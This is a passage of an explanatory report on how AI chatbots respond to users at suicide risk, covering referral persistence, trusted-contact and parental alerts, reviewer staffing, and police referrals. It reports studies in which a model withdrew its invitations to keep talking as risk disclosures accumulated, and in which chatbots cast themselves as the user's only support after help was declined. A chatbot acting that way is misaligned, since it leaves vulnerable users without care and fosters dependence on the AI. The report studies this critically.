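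They would prefer chatbots to act like community helpers, such as teachers or religious leaders who have learned to recognise a crisis and bring the person to better care. Such a chatbot would ask directly about the risk, stay in the conversation while it made a referral, and help the user choose a realistic next step. It might help them practise a call to a crisis line. It would also explain that trained people are more reliable than a chatbot, and would recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected.

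This argument is not based on an experiment, and several of the authors worked for Microsoft, which sells chatbots. Two others work for a company that trains people in suicide prevention. Their proposal also covers only adults and older adolescents. But Saltz and Leibowicz also conclude that ending a conversation and displaying a helpline number may not be adequate support by clinical standards, and note that such a number is not a safety plan.

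A chatbot can also withdraw without openly refusing. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 US mental health clinicians and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. In each conversation, the client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one at a time. The participants checked each of the 829 replies for five features, including empathy, a specific source of help and an invitation to keep talking.

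The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. It named a specific resource in 41% of replies and invited the client to continue the conversation in only 14%. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. The estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% if the client mentioned past self-injury in the seventh message, about a sixth of the chance if they mentioned it in the first.

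Judd and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal in response to disclosures of risk. But every message added another risk factor, so longer conversations always contained more disclosures. The model might have stopped inviting clients to continue because the conversation was longer. A comparison with equally long conversations about something harmless would help separate the two explanations. The study also tested only one model, from 2025, which was comparable to GPT-4o mini on academic tests, and newer chatbots behave quite differently.

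Goel and colleagues recommend that a chatbot refuse to give self-harm instructions but remain willing to talk about the distress behind the request. This approach resolves much of the disagreement, but it leaves open how long the conversation should last and whether the chatbot should keep recommending help after the user has declined it.

### When the user declines help

Nepal, Heo and colleagues studied the second problem in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (September 2026). They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation began with one of 15 statements, based on the C-SSRS, that expressed a wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide or suicidal intent.

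Each time the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. As soon as a reply contained no recommendation, or after the tenth refusal, the user asked to change the subject and began talking about medieval history.

Of the chatbots' first replies, 99.7% recommended outside help. Their later replies differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help after an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash after 9.94. The table shows results for six of the chatbots.

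| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Asked about safety, in replies to refusals | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 97.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 90.7% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76.0% |

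The first and last columns give shares of conversations, and the middle one gives a share of replies.

How often a chatbot repeats its recommendation to seek help is a poor measure of quality on its own. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its recommendation almost every time but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 immediately stopped recommending help, but it asked about safety in every reply to a refusal and returned to the recommendation in about three quarters of conversations after the user changed the subject.

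The script probably makes chatbots like Claude look less persistent than they would be with a real person. The user changed the subject after the first reply without a recommendation, so the study cannot show whether the chatbot would have repeated the recommendation two messages later. A counsellor who paused to listen before suggesting a helpline again would also get a low score. For Claude Opus 5.5, the results after a refusal are based on little more than one reply per conversation.

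Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (correlation of −0.80). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 answered a refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." This may comfort the user, but it may also reinforce the idea that they need nobody else.

In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one persisted less. Average persistence fell by about half across OpenAI's two pairs. Nepal and colleagues could not determine why. Companies may have trained the models to sound less repetitive or to respect what the user wants, and either could make them persist less as a side effect.

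The chatbots also adjusted only slightly to the severity of the user's first statement. On average, they kept making recommendations through 1.26 more refusals when the user stated an intent to die than when the user expressed a wish to be dead. The number of refusals differed far more between chatbots. Severity had a stronger effect on whether the chatbot returned to the recommendation after the change of subject. It did so in 68.4% of conversations that began with intent and 40.0% of those that began with a wish to be dead.

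Almost none of the chatbots asked why the user was declining help. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2.0% asked what stood in the way. The answer could change the advice, because someone afraid that their family will overhear a phone call could use a text line, and someone who had a bad experience with one service might accept another. Training for community helpers emphasises this kind of problem-solving, which a chatbot could try instead of repeating a helpline number or dropping the subject.

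The researchers tested the underlying models without a system prompt and outside the companies' own apps, so a user of Claude.ai might still see a banner after the model stopped mentioning helplines. Every chatbot also received the same scripted refusals, whereas a real person might explain themselves or change their mind.

### Whether people use the helplines

Showing a helpline number helps only if people contact the service, and there is little evidence on how many do. Nepal and colleagues, citing a trial of Google advertisements, write that only a minority of people call when they see crisis line information while searching online about suicide. They also cite research on help negation, in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. The people a flag is most likely to identify correctly may therefore be among the least likely to call.

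Chatbot users may behave differently from people using a search engine. Having already shared something about themselves, they could be more willing to talk to a person, or less willing if they feel they have already found someone to talk to. OpenAI's October 2025 and May 2026 posts report on ChatGPT's replies but not on how many users then contacted a helpline. A company could count taps on the helpline button without reading the conversation. The count would miss people who dial the number on another phone, but the company could still use it to compare two banners or two ways of making the same referral.

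A warm handoff removes some of the effort of getting help. A chatbot could ask permission, open a chat with a crisis counsellor inside the app, and stay with the user until the counsellor replied. If the user agreed, it could pass on a short summary so they would not have to explain everything again.

Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Human professionals made those handoffs, and a handoff from software may not have the same effect, because part of the benefit may come from trust in the person who makes the introduction. Saltz and Leibowicz also ask whether a chatbot can make a handoff "warm" at all.

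Crisis services would also need enough staff. Roughly 1.5 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of planning or intent each week. If 2% of them accepted a handoff, counsellors would receive 30,000 extra conversations a week. At half an hour each, these would take 15,000 hours, or the work of about 500 counsellors who each spend 30 hours a week with users. The 2% and the half hour are assumptions, and the users live in many countries and speak many languages. If a company added a handoff button without paying for more counsellors, people who had agreed to talk to someone could be left waiting in a queue.

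## Human review and alerts to a parent or chosen contact

Some people at risk will never call a helpline, so a company may instead alert someone who knows them. OpenAI and Meta have a person review the flagged conversation before sending an alert. OpenAI has described its process for adults, Trusted Contact, in the most detail.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

The process has six steps, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a help page, and the announcement that OpenAI published in May 2026:

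1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings and gives an email address and, ideally, a phone number. Each account can have only one contact.
2. The contact gets an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, the user can name someone else.
3. Automated monitoring looks for conversations that suggest a serious safety concern.
4. If it finds one, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to reach out to the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
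5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in ChatGPT. It says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in, without including any of the chat.

Giving the user the notice in step 4 is honest, and it may lead them to talk to the contact before OpenAI does. But it warns people who don't want anyone to know. They can stop writing, take back what they said or remove the contact from their settings, perhaps before a reviewer has finished.

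According to the help page, the conversation will also not go to human review if the notice does not appear. Someone who has not named a contact therefore keeps their chats private from these reviewers, but the reviewers also cannot notice if that person needs help.

OpenAI's announcement of the feature refers to self-harm, but its help page mentions only suicide, so a user who injures themselves without wanting to die may not trigger an alert. The feature works only on personal accounts, which excludes students and employees who use ChatGPT through a school or company workspace.

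### Alerts to parents

Alerts to parents came first. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI says a parent and a teenager can link their accounts if both agree. If a reviewer sees signs of acute distress in the teenager's chats, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text and push notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI also notifies the parent if the teenager unlinks the account. It accepts that some alerts will be false alarms and says it would rather alert a parent than stay silent.

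Meta launched a similar system in July 2026 for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), a dedicated AI system looks for clear references to self-harm, including subtle ones, in chats with Meta AI, and a person reviews every flagged chat. Meta says it is using this review while it improves its detection, so the review may not be permanent. Alerts began in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. The Next Web (2026) reports that the parent receives expert advice but not the teenager's exact message.

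Google had no alert to a parent or chosen contact as of early November 2026. CNA's *Google adds Gemini crisis features amid lawsuit over user's suicide* describes how Gemini has, since April, let users at risk call, text or chat with a hotline in one click, but the user has to make that contact. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, found unreleased text in Google's Android app telling children that Gemini will notify a parent about chats related to hurting themselves. Features found this way do not always launch.

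Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, has a much weaker tool. Parental Insights sends parents a weekly activity summary without any chat logs, according to Waters (2025), in *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*. The teenager has to sign up and enter the parent's email address, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). A weekly usage report may start a useful conversation at home, but it is no use in an emergency.

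| Feature | Who receives it | Who sets it up | Human review | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | One adult | The user, and the contact accepts | Always | General reason, no chat |
| ChatGPT parental alert | Parent with a linked account | Parent and teenager together | Always | Only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe |
| Meta AI parental alert | Parent using Instagram supervision | Parent and teenager, through Instagram | Always, for now | Notice and expert advice, no exact message |
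| Character.AI Parental Insights | Parent | The teenager | Not a crisis alert | Weekly activity summary |

Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT's parental alerts are unreliable. In tests by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, testers disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders from more than a dozen new teen accounts, and no alert arrived within an hour. Raj also reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* that broader tests over several weeks produced four alerts, three of them about suicide or self-harm. Some of the four came hours or days after the first crisis-level disclosure.

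OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. That could explain why new accounts produced no alerts, though the institute says it also tested accounts that had been linked for longer. The three-hour wait does not explain a delay of days. Raj does not report how many conversations should have led to an alert, so the four alerts can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The institute receives some of its funding from the AI industry, including the OpenAI Foundation. The L.A. Times reports that OpenAI checked a draft for factual accuracy but had no say over the findings.

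The three-hour wait is a problem because parents may not think of linking accounts until the evening they become worried, when the alerts would not yet work.

### What a reviewer needs to see

OpenAI says its reviewers are specially trained, but it doesn't explain in its announcement or help page how much of a conversation they read or what rule they follow. The rest of this account of a reviewer's job is therefore a suggestion, based on the difficulties of labelling and detection.

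A reviewer needs enough text to tell who is at risk, whether the words are literal and whether the danger is current. In the invented conversation about the lease and the dog, "I just won't be around" means little without the three messages before it. The reviewer also needs the chatbot's replies, since a short "yes" may be the answer to a direct question about suicide, and timestamps, since a day the user named may already have passed.

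The user's name, email address, payment details and unrelated chats can be hidden from the reviewer, who does not need them. Software can add the contact's address after the reviewer decides to send an alert. Masking names inside the conversation is riskier, because the reviewer may need to know that the "Dan" who frightens the user is also the contact.

A service could first show the reviewer the flagged message and the ten before it, and let them open more if they record a reason. This would protect most users' privacy, but the reviewer could miss the meaning of a private phrase that the user explained weeks ago. A short note about earlier signs of risk would help, as long as the reviewer could check it against the original messages.

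### A written decision rule

Two reviewers may reach different decisions about the same conversation because one worries more about missing an emergency and the other about betraying a confidence. If, for example, one alerts the contact in 80% of unclear cases and the other in 30%, the chance of an alert depends on which reviewer is on shift.

A written rule reduces this by having reviewers answer the same questions in the same order. For example:

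1. Is the user talking about their own risk, and literally? If not, don't alert. If someone else is in danger, have the chatbot help the user respond.
2. Does the text state a current intent, plan, preparation or attempt? If so, alert unless question 4 applies.
3. If it is unclear, does the rule favour alerting, or a second reader with a time limit?
4. Does anything suggest that the contact or parent is dangerous to the user? If so, a senior reviewer decides whom to contact, if anyone.

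Separate answers also show where reviewers disagree. If they agree on what the user wrote but not on what to do, the company needs a clearer rule. If they disagree on whether a farewell is fictional, the reviewers need better examples or more context. The company can measure both kinds of disagreement by occasionally giving all reviewers the same old cases. Krishnan and colleagues' comparison of three psychiatrists was a small test of this kind.

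Meta says it alerts the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. Whether this is right depends on how often ambiguous chats turn out to be emergencies, and Meta gives no figure for that. With the invented values from the discussion of thresholds, the alerts would be worthwhile if more than 20% of these chats were emergencies.

False alerts also make later ones less effective, because a parent who has received several may not open the next one right away. When Meta announced in February 2026 that it would alert parents if teenagers repeatedly searched Instagram for suicide-related terms, it said too many unnecessary notifications could make them less useful overall. PBS's *Instagram says it will notify parents* quotes the company's post.

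### How many reviewers it takes

The two-stage detector in the threshold example produces 1,853 confirmed flags a week per million users, or 185,300 a week for 100 million users. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 15,400 hours a week, which means having 92 reviewers working at all times. If each person can review for 30 hours a week, the company needs about 515 reviewers.

Without the second stage, reviewers would receive 1,141,000 flags a week, enough to keep 566 reviewers busy at every hour. They would also read the chats of almost a million people a week who were not at risk, compared with about 50,000 with the second stage.

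But the second stage also wrongly clears about 7,100 people at risk each week. Reviewers could find those people only by reading everything the first stage flagged, which would take nearly 80,000 extra hours a week, or about 11 hours for each additional person found. Some would think that worth the time. The loss of privacy is harder to justify, since for each additional person found, reviewers would have to read about 130 extra conversations from people who were not at risk.

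Ninety-two reviewers would not be enough to meet a one-hour target, because flags don't arrive evenly. If the company had 100 reviewers on duty, they could handle 1,200 flags an hour, slightly more than the average of 1,103. But if the number of flags doubled for three hours, a backlog of about 3,000 would build up, and the last person in it would wait two and a half hours. The company could schedule more staff for busy hours and review flags with explicit statements of intent first. The estimate of five minutes per flag is also only an assumption, and is probably too short for someone who has been writing for hours.

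Trusted Contact needs far fewer reviewers because OpenAI reviews only the chats of users who receive the notice. If 1% of the 100 million had a contact and were at average risk, their chats would occupy about one reviewer. People who sign up may well be at higher risk, so the real number could be several times that. A company that urges everyone to enrol will have to hire more reviewers as enrolment grows.

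Reviewers also make mistakes. If they dismissed 80% of the false flags and 5% of the true ones, 93% of the remaining alerts would be correct, but they would miss another 68 at-risk people per million users. There are no published figures on how accurate chatbot companies' reviewers are.

### Evidence from schools

The closest evidence comes from US schools, where software such as Gaggle scans what pupils write on school accounts and alerts staff to possible self-harm or violence. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) explains that schools short of money and mental health staff turned to such software to help prevent youth suicide.

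School monitoring software can flag a child at risk whom a chatbot company has missed. In November 2026, a North Carolina family sued Google over months of conversations about suicide that their 13-year-old daughter had with Gemini on a school laptop. According to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), the family alleges that school monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral", which let staff step in, while Google's products never sent an alert. No court has ruled on these claims. According to The Straits Times' *US parents sue Google after their teen daughter discussed suicidal thoughts*, Google told reporters that it was reviewing the claims and that its AI search features show hotline information.

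Many of the schools' alerts are unnecessary, however. For *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation, Lurye (2025) obtained data from the Lawrence, Kansas, school district through a public records request. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials deemed almost two thirds of them non-issues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. One student said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

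Those alerts had apparently already passed a human check. According to the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says that trained staff screen flagged material for false positives before a school sees it, though a lawsuit by Lawrence students alleges that outside contractors do the work. If Gaggle's account is right, human review left roughly two false alarms for every useful alert, which is much worse than the 93% in the calculation above. But the Lawrence figures cover every kind of alert, including suspected nudity, with no separate figure for self-harm. School officials may also have dismissed some alerts about pupils who needed help.

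In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert in one year, according to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. School officials there defend even the false alarms, and one counsellor said they gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know. A frightened parent who gets a text at midnight may find it harder than a school counsellor to turn a false alarm into a friendly chat.

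What happens after an alert also depends on who receives it. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts to the school safety program over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Those alerts may have found children in real danger, but Lurye quotes a lawyer who says many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic. Gaggle's chief executive says the software is meant to catch problems early, before they reach the police.

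It is still unclear whether any of this prevents suicides. Officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that another vendor, GoGuardian, claims counties using its software have 26% lower youth suicide rates. Those counties may differ in other ways, such as having more money for counsellors, and according to the article, no study shows how effective the software is.

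RAND describes its fuller study, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, as a preliminary examination. The study looks at how schools run these programs and what people think of them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, interprets it as showing that the software may do more harm than good. That conclusion seems too strong for a study of this kind. K-12 Dive reports that RAND recommended that districts track what happens to students after an alert. Chatbot companies could do the same for their users, with the users' consent.

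Review also creates sensitive records. According to The Independent, reporters who requested documents from the Vancouver district accidentally gained access to almost 3,500 unredacted student files, which anyone with the link could read. A chatbot company could reduce this risk by letting reviewers read conversations without downloading them and by deleting review copies after a fixed period.

### People without a contact

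An alert system can't help anyone who hasn't set it up. When NPR looked for Trusted Contact in September 2026, its reporter, her editor and several other ChatGPT users had never seen a prompt about it. A colleague who opened a new account didn't see one either. When they asked ChatGPT's voice mode about the feature, it first suggested that they were thinking of another app.

OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. It said ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who types about suicidal thoughts, and that it was working with psychologists and researchers on when to do so. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, would prefer that OpenAI offer it to all users before any emergency. The contact has up to a week to accept, so a person who signs up in the middle of a crisis may have no active contact that night.

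At the time of NPR's report, Trusted Contact did not cover voice conversations, though OpenAI said it was working on this. Someone too distressed to type may be more likely to speak, so the gap may affect people who particularly need an alert.

People who feel most alone may be the least likely to name a contact. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and she doubts that a chatbot can help them overcome that belief. But in focus groups run by psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts asked to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Trusted Contact probably suits people who have already been through a crisis better than those who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts.

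Parental alerts have similar gaps. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI automatically places users it identifies as under 18 in its teen version, but parents get no alerts unless they link their account to their child's. Consumer Reports notes that a teenager may also have a second account or use ChatGPT without logging in. When OpenAI launched parental controls, it acknowledged that its safeguards were not foolproof and advised parents to talk with their children about using AI.

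### Contacts who are not prepared

A contact may never have spoken to anyone about suicide. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* suggests starting gently, listening, and asking plainly whether the person is thinking of ending their life, since research shows that asking does not make people more suicidal. It warns against making the person feel guilty, for example by telling them how much their death would hurt others. If the person may be in immediate danger, the contact should call emergency services.

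A contact cannot tell from the alert how urgent the risk is, because "Suicide came up" could describe a passing thought or a plan for tonight. OpenAI withholds the chat to protect the user's privacy, but it could add "this may be urgent" without quoting anything. Users could decide in advance whether to allow this.

A contact may also be asleep or on a flight. OpenAI advises contacts who can't reach the person to try another way or ask someone else to check on them, but this helps only after the contact has read the message. A second contact would be a backup, but one more person would know. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that users talk to the contact before adding them. It also says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that contacts are not responsible for keeping anyone safe.

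### When the parent is the danger

Teenagers have much less choice than adults about who receives an alert. An adult can avoid choosing a violent partner as a contact, and can remove a contact who becomes violent. If a parent is abusive, or has threatened to throw a gay child out, an alert may put the child in more danger. Even an alert without a transcript can lead the parent to demand the phone and read everything.

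School monitoring of students' online activity has led to unwanted disclosure of details about their sexuality, according to a Center for Democracy and Technology report cited by the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University. There seem to be no figures on how often alerts lead to violence or rejection at home.

Neither OpenAI's post on parental controls nor Meta's on its alerts describes an exception for dangerous parents. OpenAI says only that it takes teenagers' privacy seriously and will share no more than parents or emergency responders need to keep a teenager safe. Meta quotes Larry Magid, head of the online safety group ConnectSafely, who believes that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if their child may be at risk.

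A service could let teenagers name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, for reviewers to alert if the chat suggests that a parent is the problem. Reviewers can't verify an accusation of abuse, and some teenagers might make a false one to stop their parents from finding out. But the other adult would still hear that the teenager needs help, so a false accusation would do less harm than an alert to an abusive parent. If the teenager has named nobody else, the reviewer may have to choose between alerting an unsafe parent, child protection services or the police.

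## Deciding whether to contact emergency services

If the user never named a contact, or the contact does not answer, a company can still ask the police or an ambulance service to go to the user. AI companies seem to do this rarely for self-harm, if at all. Facebook and crisis lines have much more experience with it, which gives some idea of what a chatbot company would need to do the same.

### What the companies say they do

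OpenAI has published the most on this question, and its policy depends on the user's age. In August 2025, the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, although it might refer users who posed an imminent threat to others. Three weeks later, its chief executive wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

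The promise had become less definite by the end of September, when OpenAI said in its post on parental controls that it was still working out when and how to contact the police or other emergency services. It does not appear to have published the result or said whether it has ever contacted them.

| Company | Public position on contacting police about self-harm | As of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, adults | Does not refer these cases | August 2025 |
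| OpenAI, under-18s | Will contact the authorities if harm is imminent and it cannot reach the parents | September 2025 |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI | No known practice of doing so | February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | No public policy on self-harm | February 2026 |

The 2026 rows come from Saltz and Leibowicz, who knew of no company that escalated self-harm cases to law enforcement. For OpenAI, they cite only the August 2025 statement, which came before the exception for minors, so their survey is weak evidence of whether OpenAI has used that exception.

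None of these companies appears to have announced a change since. OpenAI's April post *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists crisis resources, alerts to parents and a planned trusted contact feature as its measures for users in distress. In the most serious cases, ChatGPT tells people to seek emergency help themselves. The post mentions the police only when discussing harm to others.

OpenAI has not said how long it would wait for a parent to respond under the exception for minors. A parent who is asleep may not see the alert until morning, which could be too late. It is also unclear whether the exception covers teenagers who have never linked their account to a parent's. If it does, OpenAI could contact the police first, even if the parents were at home and would have answered the phone.

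The exception could also apply to some adults. Altman wrote that OpenAI would treat a user as a minor if it was unsure of their age. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that adults mistakenly placed in the teen version can confirm their age through an outside company. An adult who has not done this might get a police visit that OpenAI's policy for adults rules out.

### The 200 police referrals

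On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, what kinds of threat they concerned, or how many it had made in earlier quarters.

OpenAI's referrals probably all concerned harm to others. OpenAI presented them as a way to disrupt violent plots, and according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, which covers a British public inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls, they involved credible and imminent attack planning. But without a breakdown, nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that some also involved self-harm, for example if a user planned a murder-suicide.

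OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that its referrals help. One was about cyberstalking in Florida, so either the referrals cover more than attack planning or the Head Topics summary is too narrow. The other was about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. Rijo writes that the authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August. That puts his arrest in June, so his case cannot be one of the 200.

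The Brazilian case shows how slow the route to local police can be. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, and only then could Brazilian police act. This may be fast enough when someone discusses a plan for two months, but not when a user intends to die tonight. The man's lawyer, who denies that the man is guilty, complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. A self-harm referral would also need both sides of the conversation.

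OpenAI already has much of the staff and procedure it would need for self-harm referrals. According to its April post, trained reviewers assess each flagged account, and the most serious cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. Mental health experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI has not shown that this process can reach a decision within minutes.

The number of referrals would be another problem. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI's estimate came to about 1.2 million people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Referring one in 1,000 of them would mean 1,200 referrals a week, or about 15,600 a quarter, nearly 80 times the 200 or so that OpenAI reported.

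Companies may still face pressure to refer more people. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had asked repeatedly about gun violence. It did not tell the police because it had not identified credible and imminent planning. She later killed eight people and then herself. Brian Fishman of OpenAI told the Southport Inquiry that the referral process had improved since then. A company could face the same criticism after a suicide if its reviewers had read the conversation and called nobody.

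### Facebook's programme

Facebook faced this decision several years before chatbot companies did. In 2017, it began using software to find posts and live videos in which people seemed suicidal, and that November it announced it was extending the programme beyond the United States. The software analysed each post and its comments. A comment such as "Are you OK?" could raise the post's risk score, because a friend may recognise a change that software would miss.

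Trained reviewers then read the post. They could have Facebook show the person support options or, if the danger seemed immediate, ask local first responders to do a welfare check. Facebook left out the European Union, where privacy law gives special protection to health data.

Facebook announced how many welfare checks the programme had led to, but it does not appear to have published what happened during them. The number of checks is weak evidence of benefit because it would be the same whether the people visited were safe or were rescued.

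Facebook also had information that a chatbot company often lacks. Its users are supposed to give their real names, and many list a home town, a workplace and relatives. A post usually has an audience, so friends may call for help before the company does. A ChatGPT user may have given only an email address, and may be telling the chatbot something because nobody else will see it. The chatbot company would therefore know less about where to send help, and sending it would intrude more on the user's privacy.

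### Active rescue at crisis lines

Many crisis lines treat active rescue as a last resort. Centres in the US 988 network are supposed to use the least intrusive step that will keep the caller safe. A counsellor first tries to agree on a step with the caller, such as asking a relative to come over. Active rescue is for a caller at imminent risk who cannot or will not agree to any such step.

Only a small percentage of 988 contacts end with an emergency dispatch, and callers consent to some of those. The percentage is low because many people contact 988 without being in immediate danger. Gould and colleagues (2016) studied a more relevant group, callers whom counsellors had judged to be at imminent risk. Even on these calls, counsellors usually persuaded the caller to cooperate, and sent help without that cooperation in only a minority of cases. The data came from the counsellors' own reports,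 so it is better evidence of what they did than of whether it worked.

Not every crisis line uses active rescue. Trans Lifeline, a US service run by and for transgender people, does not call emergency services without the caller's consent. There seems to be no study of whether its callers fare better or worse than similar people who call 988. Such a comparison would be hard to make, because people who fear the police may choose a line because of this policy.

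A chatbot company cannot simply copy the 988 rule, which depends on a trained person having tried and failed to get the caller's agreement. A reviewer who reads a transcript has not sought the user's agreement. The chatbot may have, but nobody knows whether refusing a chatbot means the same as refusing a person.

Saltz and Leibowicz add that clinicians accept a duty of care and work within enforceable legal limits on when to involve the police. They also follow structured assessments and treatment plans. Chatbot companies have begun to write such procedures, but they have no patient relationship with the user and usually cannot follow up after the crisis.

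### From the reviewer's decision to the front door

When a reviewer decides that an adult user needs help immediately, the first task is to find out who the user is. The account may contain only a nickname and an email address, and the billing name on a paid account could belong to a partner or parent. A crisis line caller can be anonymous too, but the counsellor can ask for a name and explain why it matters.

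Finding the user's location can be hard. An IP address often identifies only a city or region, and a virtual private network can make the user appear to be in another country. The internet provider may be able to match the IP address to a household, but the law may not allow it to share that information. A billing address may be out of date, and a street the user mentioned in an earlier chat may be a friend's.

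Crisis lines also have some difficulty locating people. When someone calls 911 on a mobile phone, the network normally sends the phone's location to the call centre, but a 988 counsellor does not automatically get a precise position. However, the counsellor usually has a phone number and can keep the person talking while emergency services ask the phone company to locate the phone.

The reviewer then has to reach the right call centre. Emergency numbers connect callers to a nearby centre, so a reviewer in San Francisco who dials 911 will not reach the police in Chicago. The United States alone has thousands of these centres. A global company would need a current list of direct numbers for every country it serves, and someone on duty who speaks the language. Crisis centres often know their local dispatchers and may have agreed on procedures with them.

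Next, the reviewer has to decide what to tell the dispatcher. A useful report would include:

- what the user wrote about their intent, and when
- whether an attempt seems to be under way
- how sure the company is of the name and address
- whether the chat mentions a weapon or other danger to responders
- anything that would make the visit safer, such as that the user is deaf or terrified of police

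Each detail the reviewer shares can affect how responders behave. Officers may arrive with weapons drawn if the reviewer turns an old remark about a relative's gun into "may be armed", but leaving out a real weapon may put responders in danger. OpenAI has promised to share only what responders need to protect a teenager, but it is hard to know in advance which details those are. The company can ask for an ambulance or a mental health team, though the dispatcher decides whom to send.

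The user is still in the chat while the company arranges help. A crisis counsellor can tell the caller that help is coming, stay on the line until it arrives and let the dispatcher know if the situation changes. A chatbot company would need a way to pass updates between the reviewer, the dispatcher and the chat. It would also have to decide whether to tell the user that responders are coming. Telling them is honest and makes the visit less frightening, but they might leave or harm themselves before anyone arrives.

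Responders sent to a user's address may find a person who needs urgent treatment, a person who says it was a misunderstanding, or a stranger who has never used the chatbot. If the person seems to be in danger but refuses help, the law in many places allows the police to take them for a psychiatric evaluation. The company may never learn what happened, which leaves its reviewers unable to tell which of their decisions were right.

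Most of these problems don't arise if the user makes the call. The call goes to the right centre, a mobile phone can send its location, and the user can answer the dispatcher's questions. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it would add one-click access to emergency services. Such access is probably the most useful thing a chatbot can offer in an emergency, as long as the user is willing and able to use it.

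### What the evidence says about outcomes

There are no published outcomes for police visits requested by chatbot companies. The available evidence covers other groups, each of which differs from chatbot users in important ways.

The most serious risk is that police kill the person they came to help. The Washington Post has kept a database of people shot dead by on-duty US police since 2015, and a substantial minority of them showed signs of mental illness. It covers all kinds of police encounters, from robberies to welfare checks, but leaves out injuries, deaths from other causes and visits that ended peacefully, so it doesn't show the risk of a single welfare check. That risk is probably small in most cases, though higher for some minority groups.

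Some cities send teams without police to certain emergency calls, such as the mental health clinician and paramedic in Denver's STAR programme. Dee and Pyne (2022) found that reports of less serious crimes fell in the areas STAR served, but they did not study suicide. The programme was also meant for calls without weapons or violence, so dispatchers might still send police to an armed person who was planning suicide. A chatbot company cannot count on such a team being available, because many places do not have one and some teams do not work at night.

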